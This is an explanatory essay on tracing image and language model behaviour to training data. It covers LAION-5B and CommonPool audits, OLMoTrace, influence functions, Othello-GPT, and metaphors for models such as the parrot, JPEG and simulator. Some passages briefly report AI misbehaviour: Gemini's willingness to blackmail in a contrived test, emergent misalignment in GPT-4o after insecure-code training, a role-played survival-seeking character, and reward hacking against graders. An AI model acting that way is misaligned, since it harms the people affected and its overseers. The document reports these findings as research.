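Thiel could do this audit because the dataset was public, whereas no outsider could run the same check on the pictures used to train CLIP. But the audit came more than a year after the developers of Stable Diffusion trained version 1, and some of the delay was avoidable. LAION's own software had given nearly all the matching pictures a score above 0.99 for unsafe content. Schuhmann and colleagues had chosen to label unsafe pictures and leave most of them in the dataset so that others could study how to filter them. LAION's leaders had also discussed the possibility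 of abuse material in public chats, according to a 404 Media report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on the old version. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing such models where feasible. Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion, later removed version 1.5 from the website Hugging Face (PetaPixel, *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM*, 2024). By then, people had been downloading it for nearly two years.

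Later datasets have benefited from the clean-up. *MONET* (2026) kept only the English LAION images that are also in the safer version of Re-LAION-5B, a step that removed 1.29 million images. It then removed another 1.19 million that at least one of several automatic detectors had flagged.

### Audits by sample

DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, has 12.8 billion image-text pairs, which would take over 1,700 years to view. A team other than LAION released it in April 2023, though *Models All The Way Down* credits it to LAION and dates it after the scandal. Hong, Hutson and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of the dataset and found images of credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025).

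For example, to count résumés, the researchers used a program to search the text inside the pictures, and it found 3,634 downloadable images that might be job applications. People checked these and kept the 805 that were legible and seemed genuine. For 168 of them, the researchers could match at least three details to a real person's online profile or a news article. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole dataset, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000. Since the search surely missed some, 136,000 is safe to quote as a minimum.

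The team also checked CommonPool's download program, which protects privacy by blurring the faces that a detector has found. In a sample of 100,000 pictures, the researchers used a second detector to help them find 854 with human faces where the first had found none. This suggests that at least 100 million pictures in the full dataset have faces the program fails to blur, though most of them are small.

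Auditors of such datasets can download fewer of the images each year because links stop working. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, tried about a million links from Re-LAION-5B and retrieved only 464,161 images. If the missing images differ from the surviving ones, an audit describes a somewhat different dataset from the one Stable Diffusion was trained on in 2022.

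The audits also depend on models. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used two programs to guess the sex of nearly 80,000 faces. The estimated share of men was 57% to 61% with one program and over 70% with the other. The study's margin of error, about half a percentage point, covers only sampling error. The choice of program changes the estimate by about twenty times as much. With either program, men, white people and adults under 40 are overrepresented.

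### From the data to the model

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring how much of a model's behaviour the data can explain. The team used a nearly complete copy, from September 2022, of LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. They used software to label the apparent gender of almost 200 million people in the pictures. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in pictures whose captions use the word. They then generated about 100 pictures of each category with Stable Diffusion and calculated the share of women in those.

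The two shares had a correlation of 0.80, so a straight line through the data accounts for 64% of the differences between categories. If most sailors in the dataset are men, most of the sailors Stable Diffusion draws will probably be men too. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a straight line accounted for 57% to 71% of the differences, depending on the test pictures. The remaining third or so might come from indirect associations between words, exaggeration during training or errors in the labels. Curved lines improved the prediction by only one to three percentage points. The results for race were inconclusive because there were too few pictures of people who aren't white.

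Even the 64% figure is a correlation. Stable Diffusion also relies on CLIP's text network, which was trained on OpenAI's unpublished pictures and may have picked up the same stereotypes from them. A firmer test would be to change the share of women among the sailors in the training data, retrain the model and see whether its images change.

A successful prediction of this kind still wouldn't explain how the model makes a picture. In the prompt about a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the word "rusty" also affected the shed. If a search of LAION-5B showed that most rusty shovels stand in dilapidated sheds, that would suggest where the association came from. But *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the captions are bits of alt text and product names, unlike the prompts that users write. That would make it hard to tell which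 pictures mattered for this prompt, and the search wouldn't show which parts of the network spread the rust from the shovel to the walls.

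## OLMo, a language model whose training text can be searched

Although LAION-5B was public, part of what shaped Stable Diffusion stayed hidden because OpenAI never published the pictures used to train CLIP. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, discloses far more about its OLMo language models, publishing the weights, training code, training data and intermediate checkpoints. OLMo is therefore a test of whether openness is enough to explain a language model.

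*Olmo 3* (2025) introduced models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 gathered a corpus called Dolma 3, about 9.3 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedias, and used a selection of 5.9 trillion tokens for the main phase of training. Ai2's newest release, from 30 November 2026, contains five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, and the release includes 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

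A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 5,700 years to read them. The training text for the largest Olmicro model would take about 30,000 years.

### Counting what nobody can read

Computers can search such a corpus and count what it contains, which alone reveals a lot. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did both with ten collections of training text, including the English captions of LAION-5B. About half of those captions were duplicates, and the most common, "Front Cover", appeared a million times. Keeping one copy of each caption would shrink the collection by 39%. In The Pile, a popular corpus from 2020, nearly 1% of the documents were exactly 8,194 characters long. These were mathematics exercises that someone had cut off at that length.

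Personal data was also common. The English part of one web corpus, mC4, contained an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers, or about one phone number per page. The phone number estimate is rough because only 66 of the 100 matches the team checked by hand were phone numbers.

Elazar and colleagues also searched four corpora for the questions of 82 tests that developers use to compare models. For 15 of the tests, at least one corpus contained 5% or more of the questions. RedPajama, a corpus that follows the training data recipe of Meta's first Llama model, contained every question of COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. A model trained on RedPajama could therefore do well on COPA from memory. Because the search looked only for the questions, it could count pages that didn't give the answers. It also missed reworded questions.

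OLMo's developers also used early results from the survey to find bugs in the program that removed duplicates from the first version of Dolma.

### Searching trillions of tokens in seconds

Counts describe the corpus as a whole, but a user may also want to know where a particular answer from OLMo came from. Ai2 offers a tool for this, described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). The tool highlights the parts of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

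The search depends on a suffix array, which is a sorted list of all the places where a text could start. Take the six-word text "the tower is in the city". Starting at each word in turn gives six shorter texts, and sorting them alphabetically gives this list:

| Line | Starts at word | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | city |
| 2 | 4 | in the city |
| 3 | 3 | is in the city |
| 4 | 5 | the city |
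| 5 | 1 | the tower is in the city |
| 6 | 2 | tower is in the city |

The suffix array is the middle column. Because the list is sorted, all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. To count "the", a program only has to find the first and last lines that begin with it, lines 4 and 5. It can find each one by starting in the middle and discarding half of the remaining list at every step, which takes a little over 40 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

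*Infini-gram* (2024) presented the search engine that OLMoTrace uses. Its index takes up 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the array. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the engine counts a phrase's occurrences in under 20 milliseconds on average. The index for the 4.6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 2 is about 32 terabytes, which Liu and colleagues keep on fast disks.

OLMoTrace first finds the longest match starting at each word of the answer. Suppose the answer is "the tower was in the city". The program looks up where this would go in the sorted list, between lines 5 and 6. The longest match must be with one of these two lines, and line 5 shares "the tower". The longest match starting at "in" is "in the city". The matches starting at the other words are either empty or contained in these two, so the program drops them. It also drops matches that run across the end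 of a sentence.

A real answer has many matches, most of them uninteresting. The program therefore multiplies the frequencies of the words in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, "in" 2%, "city" 0.02% and "tower" 0.002%, the product is 1 in 1 million for "the tower" and 1 in 5 million for "in the city", so "in the city" would rank higher because it is longer.

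For each remaining match, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches, then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores each document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's question and the whole answer.

The search covers all 3.2 billion documents that OLMo 2 trained on, including the examples used to train it as an assistant. It took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer in a test on 98 conversations, where the answers averaged 458 tokens. To evaluate the ranking, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each document's relevance from 0 to 3. The top-ranked documents averaged 1.82, and 63% of them got a 2 or a 3. GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with a human expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the team had also used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the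 system, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn that the training documents OLMoTrace retrieves should not be interpreted as having caused the model's output, or as evidence that the output is true. Ai2 nevertheless promised, when it announced OLMo 3, that OLMoTrace lets people see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

The warning is right, as the paper's own examples show. OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found ten training documents with the same words. Removing any one of them would almost certainly have changed nothing. A page stating that the Space Needle opened for Seattle's fair in April 1962 would not match, though it may have taught the model just as much. In another example, OLMo solved a competition problem using a calculation, ending in 210, that also appears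 in its training data. But this is the textbook way to count how many ways 4 things can be chosen from 10, and any model that could do the calculation would probably write the same line.

Small changes to a text can hide its source from OLMoTrace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that appear in many files, so the true source no longer ranked first.

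A match shows that the model could have learned a phrase from its training text, which helps in checking whether an expression is as original as it looks. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, it used the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in a piece of hobbit fan fiction in its training text. Longer matches are stronger evidence of memorisation. Several hundred words in a row are very unlikely to match by chance, which is why memorised books have become the subject of court cases.

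### Estimating the effect of one document

Since nobody can retrain a large model without each document in turn, researchers estimate a document's effect from the finished model. Many use influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. For a document d and an answer q, the formula is

$$\text{influence}(d,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

L is the error, and ∇L is the list of its slopes with respect to all the weights. H, the Hessian, records how each slope changes as each weight changes. The formula compares the direction in which training on the document moves the weights with the direction that would improve the answer, and adjusts for how sharply the error on the rest of the data rises when the weights move. The result is the rate at which the error on the answer falls as the document counts for more in training. Dividing this rate by the number of documents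 and adding the result to the error gives an estimate of the error without the document.

This is easy to check in a model with a single weight, w. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and its error on each number x is (w − x)²/2. Training moves w to their average, 3, and H is 1. If the right answer to a question is 5, the model's error on it is (3 − 5)²/2 = 2, and the slope of that error is −2.

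| Number removed | Its slope | Influence | Estimated change in error | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −4 | −1.33 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.67 | −0.88 |
| 6 | −3 | 6 | +2.00 | +4.13 |

The estimates get the order right but not the sizes, because the formula assumes a tiny change to the data and removing a third of it is a big one. Removing one page among billions is a tiny change, so this inaccuracy hardly matters for OLMo. Other assumptions are less safe. For example, the formula assumes that training has reduced the model's error to its minimum, but developers of large models usually stop well before that.

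H is also far too big to compute, with 49 billion billion entries for 7 billion weights. Researchers therefore treat each layer separately, and a method called EK-FAC builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this replaces 280 trillion numbers with about 34 million. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that, on a very small model, leaving out the attention weights as well cut the time per estimate by a quarter but lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52.

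Grosse, Bae and others at Anthropic were the first to apply influence functions to language models with 810 million parameters or more, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The most influential training passages often shared words with the answer in the smaller models, but were more often about the same idea in the larger ones. Surprisingly, a passage lost nearly all its influence if the order of its two key phrases was reversed. So a page that mentions Paris before the Eiffel Tower might have little influence on the answer to a prompt that begins with the tower.

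These results deserve some caution because Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against an approximation of retraining, which starts from the finished weights and takes less computation. They also studied models that had not been trained as assistants and were all smaller than the assistant whose answers they wanted to explain. They were unsure how far their conclusions applied to that assistant.

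### Tests against retraining

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several studies found that influence estimates only weakly match the actual effects of deleting or reweighting the data.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found one reason. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK, a fast method from 2023, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document. When each fact had 50, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Yet BM25, which only compares words and knows nothing about the model, did well throughout. (The invented names made this easy, since they hardly occurred anywhere else.)

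The usual measure of error causes this problem. If the trained model gives a token a probability of p, the slopes for that token include a factor of 1 − p. A crucial word that the model now predicts with 99% confidence has its slopes multiplied by 0.01, while an irrelevant word with a probability of 30% has its slopes multiplied by 0.7. As the model learns a fact better, the signal linking that fact to its source document therefore gets weaker, and averaging over the whole document weakens it further. When Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document, the simplest method they tried went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them in one of the harder settings.

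They then tested the change by retraining a model, using a set of facts that, as *TRAK* (2023) explains, a model can get right only after extra training on a collection of short texts. When they removed the texts that TRAK's original scores ranked highest and trained again, accuracy on the facts fell by 8%. Without the factor, it fell by 40%. With EK-FAC, it fell by 30% using the original scores and by 46% with both changes. So the corrected scores do pick out texts that affect the model's accuracy, at least for short facts and a small collection.

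Researchers have run similar tests on image generators. For each generated picture, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) removed the 1,000 training images that seemed most influential, trained a new model from scratch and generated the picture again from the same random noise. In the paper's examples, the new pictures were clearly distorted. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) considers such retraining the only reliable test of these methods, despite the time it takes. *GUDA* (2026) estimates the influence of whole groups of training images, which may suit an artist better than a score for each image. Nobody has run the retraining test on Stable Diffusion, where each test would mean training on hundreds of millions of images again.

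### Tracing social reasoning to literature

Measuring influence by group may also work better for text. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and others at Georgia Tech tried to trace OLMo 3's ability to judge everyday social situations to its training data. They report that influence scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so they sorted the data into 576 categories by topic and format and added up the scores in each.

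Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that the team sampled 5.68 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion documents, or about 10,000 per category. Answers on a test of social reasoning depended unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. Knowledge of social science, by contrast, came from much the same expository writing as knowledge of natural science.

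The team then trained OLMo 3 to forget the most influential documents in the literature category. Its social reasoning was worse afterward than when it was trained to forget random documents from the same category. This is decent evidence that the scores identify documents that affect social reasoning, though the team claims only "partial causal validation". Making a trained model forget documents may cause damage that training it without them would not.

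The study's result is about kinds of writing, so it can't be used to identify the story from which OLMo learned that people dislike being interrupted, and quite possibly there was no such story.

### When removing the examples doesn't help

Behaviour should be easier to trace to data from the later training phase, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, because that phase uses far fewer examples. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual examples in its public preference data, which show better and worse answers, and tested targeted fixes.

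Searching the training text does not always show where a behavior comes from. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied habits that Google's Gemini picks up during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), such as confusion about today's date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Developers often have one model, the teacher, write the training examples for another. Engels and Nanda compared Gemini with OLMo and concluded that the date confusion and the blackmail mostly came from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers got rid of the habit, but deleting the prompts did not. They still don't know which examples, or which features of the examples, pass the habit on.

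This is a problem for any method that defines a cause as something whose removal changes the outcome. If hundreds of examples each teach the same habit, the model can learn it without any small group of them, so every example could get a low score. New answers from another teacher may work because they teach the model something else, which deleting examples can't do.

Other models wrote some of OLMo's training text, which also limits how far its origins can be traced. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists synthetic mathematics among the 100 billion tokens of a later training stage, and one family of problems makes up about 1.1% of those tokens. Anyone can look up these problems, but to find out why they are phrased as they are, one would have to examine the model that wrote them.

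### A day to train a model without Paris

Because the data is open, anyone with the disk space can check whether a test question was in OLMo's training data, how often a sentence occurs, or what Ai2 added late in training. Researchers can also use the checkpoints to estimate when a model learned something. If an Olmicro model fails to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" correctly at step 39,000 and first succeeds at step 40,000, it probably learned what it was missing between those two steps.

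Finding out which documents were responsible still takes an experiment, but retraining a small model without the suspected documents is now practical. According to Ai2, the main training phase of the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. The main tests of attribution methods by Yu and colleagues took 2,400 processor-hours, enough for about a dozen such runs, though on newer chips. In about ten days, a university group could train the model five times with every page that mentions both Paris and the Eiffel Tower and five times without those pages. It would need the repeats because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

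The answer would be for a model with 275 million parameters and might not hold at other sizes, because Grosse and colleagues found that influence changes a lot with size. It would also show only whether the model needs those pages to answer "Paris", not which heads and neurons connect the tower with the city. To find those, the group would have to compare the internals of the two sets of models, using patching or attribution graphs. OLMo is one of the few models for which they could do both the training experiment and the internal comparison.

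## Verbal comparisons for language and image models

Few people will ever retrain a model to see what some of its data contributed. Most instead reason about language models by comparing them to parrots, compressed pictures or actors. Like a theory, each comparison explains some of what models do and implies predictions that may turn out wrong.

### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to probabilities, "but without any reference to meaning".

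The argument behind this came from a 2020 paper by the linguists Bender and Koller. Language pairs form, such as marks on a page, with meaning, which Bender (2024) defines in lecture slides as a relationship between linguistic form and something outside language. Training text contains only form, so a model has nothing from which to learn meaning.

Bender and Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never come across the things the words refer to.

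The comparison is accurate about readers, who assume that fluent text comes from someone who means it and supply much of the coherence themselves. In an interview with Angwin, Gebru described a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" on Facebook. The site translated it as "attack them", and police arrested him. The translation was fluent, so nothing in it showed signs of a mistake.

But Bender, Gebru and colleagues also denied that a model's text is grounded in any model of the world, and researchers can test that.

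### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where players put their discs, so it omits these colour changes, even when one move changes a whole row.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such records of random legal games. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%.

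They then trained probes to work out the state of each square from the activations. In the seventh of the eight layers, the probes misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. These probes were themselves small neural networks, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the probes rather than the model may have computed the board.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", which let a simple linear probe recover the state of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared such a probe with a guess that assumed no disc ever changed colour. The probe recovered 92% of what that guess missed.

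The strongest evidence comes from interventions. Li and colleagues altered the model's activations to change one disc on its internal board, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when the activations were left unaltered. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

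So a model trained only on form can represent the situation that produced the form, and use that representation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, also learned the board's layout when trained on Othello.

The internal board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does, though. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that the model also relies on brittle rules of thumb. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% late in the game. They also cite Vafa and others, who found that a version trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board.

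Othello is also an unusually easy case because the list of moves fully determines the board, whereas text about bears leaves out much about them. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) therefore accepts that Othello-GPT uses a board representation, but argues that calling this representation a "world model" doesn't settle whether language models understand the world in general.

### New proofs and an old argument

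Bender told TIME that expecting a machine-learning system to learn things that aren't in its training data is expecting magic. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

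No training text contained these proofs, since nobody had found one. The text surely contained the ingredients, so one could still call the proofs a recombination. But if "stitching together" includes proving VP ≠ VNP, the phrase no longer helps us predict what a model will be unable to do.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about meaning. Lean checks only the form of a proof, so someone defending the stochastic parrot comparison can reply that mathematics is the field where a model can do the most with form alone. I find that reply consistent, but the comparison then loses most of its interest for people who wanted to know what models could do.

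In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued that the mathematical results announced that summer were less novel than they looked, and that words like "superintelligence" make products seem powerful while helping companies avoid responsibility. The essay came out in September, two months before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Its objection about novelty is hard to extend to those proofs, but its point about responsibility doesn't depend on how good the mathematics is.

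The meaning of the phrase has also changed. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell, another author of the 2021 paper, now says that "AI systems", as distinct from language models, are not stochastic parrots. The post concludes that the critique is refuted on some readings and valid on others. That seems right to me. The claim about readers has held up well, the claim about communicative intent is still a philosophical question, and the claim that language models don't represent the world is false at least for Othello-GPT.

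### A blurry JPEG of the web

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web in the *New Yorker* in February 2023. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and the viewing program fills the gaps with something plausible. Chiang's main example was a photocopier that stored similar-looking parts of a page only once. When it copied a floor plan with three rooms of different sizes, it labeled all three with the same area. The labels were sharp, but two were wrong. Chiang suggested that a chatbot's invented facts arise in a similar way.

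There is an exact link between prediction and compression. If a sender and a receiver run the same model, a method called arithmetic coding lets them transmit a text in almost exactly

$$\text{bits}=\sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{p_i}$$

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.24, it costs 2.06 bits, and if it had 0.67, only 0.58. The error that training reduces is the same quantity in different units, so a model that learns to predict text better also learns to compress it better. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and others at Google DeepMind used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress small pieces of photographs. It reduced them to 43.4% of their size, while the standard PNG format managed 58.5%. (This leaves out the size of the model, which is far larger than the savings.)

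That kind of compression is lossless because the receiver gets the bits as well as the model. The blur arises when someone has only the weights, without those bits.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris and others, 2025) measured how much information the weights can hold by training small models on random strings. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. If this also applies to larger models, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 can store about 115 billion bits. Its main training phase used 5.9 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.02 bits per token. A typical token needs perhaps 3 bits even when well compressed, so the model could store less than 1% of the text word for word.

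### Sharp spots in the blur

The model doesn't have to divide that space evenly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and others gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, this probability was above one half in Llama 3.1 70B. To reach one half, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average (0.986 to the power of 50 is about 0.5). The team could also get the model to produce nearly the whole book from only the opening words of the first chapter.

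Memorising a book of 100,000 tokens at 3 bits per token takes 300,000 bits, about a millionth of what a model with 70 billion parameters could hold by Morris's estimate. Yet most of the books that Cooper and colleagues tested were memorised far less than Harry Potter. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%. The difference is probably due to repetition, since copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the web.

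Image models can also reproduce pictures from their training data. In 2023, Carlini and others took the captions of 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption. Their program identified 94 of the training pictures among the results, a tiny share even though the pictures were chosen because they were likely to be memorised.

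The comparison to a JPEG explains why language models get details wrong, but it misleads people about where detail is lost. A JPEG loses detail about equally across the whole image, whereas a language model may have memorized one novel and retained only the gist of another.

Chiang also suggested that his comparison would gain support if companies refused to train new models on the output of old ones, since repeatedly saving a JPEG makes it worse. Developers now routinely train on model output, such as the synthetic mathematics in OLMo 3, though they usually select or check it first. The comparison holds up better without such checks. Shumailov and others reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output get worse and lose the rarer kinds of text first.

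### Two courts and one question

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich had to decide whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into Britain. Getty had dropped its claim about the model's training because it had no evidence that any of it took place in Britain. The judge, Joanna Smith, ruled on 4 November that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had.

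A week later, the Regional Court in Munich decided a case that GEMA, a German society for music rights, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had output much of the text in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular training data and only reflect what they learned from the whole training set. The court held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance, so the models must contain them. It also held that this counted as reproduction even if the text existed only as probabilities.

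The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they applied different laws to different facts. GEMA could show that the model output its lyrics, while Getty argued that making the weights was enough, without claiming that they contained its pictures. Research on memorisation suggests that whether a model contains copies has to be asked separately for each work. For Llama 3.1 70B, the results would be very different for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*.

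In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of the infringing copy. The Munich judgment was still open to appeal when the court announced it, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

### Simulators and role play

In *Simulators*, a long LessWrong post from September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus compared GPT to the laws of physics, which apply to a thief and a saint alike and don't share the aims of either. Janus argued that we should likewise distinguish the model from the characters it produces, which the post calls simulacra. This distinction helps explain why the same model can be polite in one conversation and threatening in the next, which the comparisons to a parrot and a JPEG explain poorly.

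One can write the idea as a formula. If c stands for the possible characters behind a text, then

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{text})=\sum_c P(c\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{next}\mid c,\text{text})$$

Suppose the only candidate characters are a travel guide, who would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" 90% of the time, and a joker, who would do so 10% of the time. If the earlier text makes the guide 80% likely, the probability of "Paris" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If a few jokes then lower the guide's probability to 30%, the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.34, although the model knows as much about the tower as before. This is an idealisation, since nobody has found a list of characters with probabilities inside a model, but it explains why a wrong answer in a strange context is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the right one.

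Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed a similar view in *Role play with large language models* (*Nature*, 2023). They give the example of a guessing game in which the model has supposedly thought of an object and the user asks yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. A person would have picked one at the start. (Models can sometimes commit in advance, as Claude's planned rhymes show.)

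They also warn against taking comfort from the idea. A model that is only playing a character who wants to survive can still do real damage if it can send emails or run programs.

The role-play comparison fits base models best, since they learn only to continue other people's text. Later training makes one character, the assistant, much more likely than all others, but the comparison still helps to explain a strange result from 2025. Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. Afterwards it gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same in both cases, so the training seems to have taught the model what sort of character it was.

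The comparison fits even less well when a model is trained on tasks with checkable answers. This training rewards whatever leads to a correct result, even if no author in the training text would have written it. If a model finds a trick that satisfies the grading program, asking what the training rewarded may be more useful than asking which character would do this.

### Libraries, markets and organisms

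In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, compare models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies rather than to characters. These technologies all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows all of it.

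Comparing a model to a library leads to good questions that the other comparisons tend to miss, such as who wrote the books, who chose them and whether the writers get paid. The investigations of LAION-5B raised much the same questions about pictures. But a library doesn't do anything with its books, so the comparison does little to explain a model that works on a task for hours by itself, and a reader who took it literally would not have expected models to produce new proofs. The market comparison works better here, because markets produce results that no participant planned.

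The phrase "grown, not built" suggests nearly the opposite. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and credited the saying to Chris Olah. It is a fair description of training, since nobody writes the model's procedures. It implies we should study models as biologists study animals, by observation and experiment, and expect surprises.

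Comparing a model to an organism can also hide the developers' choices, much as the phrase "black box" does. Researchers can do things with a model that no biologist can do with an organism, such as going back to an earlier checkpoint, changing one neuron and repeating the same step. Organisms evolved to survive and reproduce, so someone who thinks of a model as an organism may assume that it wants to survive too, which would need separate evidence.

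### What a comparison does to its audience

Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss how careless metaphors can hide harms, focusing on education. Experiments confirm that descriptions have an effect, though not always in the expected direction.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and others had people plan a trip with what they thought was a chatbot. A person wrote the replies without knowing how the team had described the chatbot. Participants who expected something like a toddler rated it more highly than those who expected a trained professional, presumably because it exceeded their expectations. But people were more inclined to try a system with an impressive description. A company may therefore gain users from a flattering comparison and then disappoint them.

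Pataranutaporn and others (2023) told each of 310 people that the same mental-health chatbot was either caring, manipulative or without motives. Of those told it was caring, 88% came to believe it, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative came to believe that. People who believed it was caring rated it as more trustworthy and effective.

These studies measured impressions, and they tested descriptions of a chatbot's skill or motives, not comparisons to parrots or JPEGs. It would be more useful to know whether a comparison helps people predict what a model will do. Researchers could give one group Chiang's essay and another the role-play paper, then ask both groups whether a model can recite a page of Harry Potter or a page of *Sandman Slim*, and whether it will name the same object twice in the guessing game. I expect each group would do well on the questions its comparison was made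 for and be overconfident on the others.
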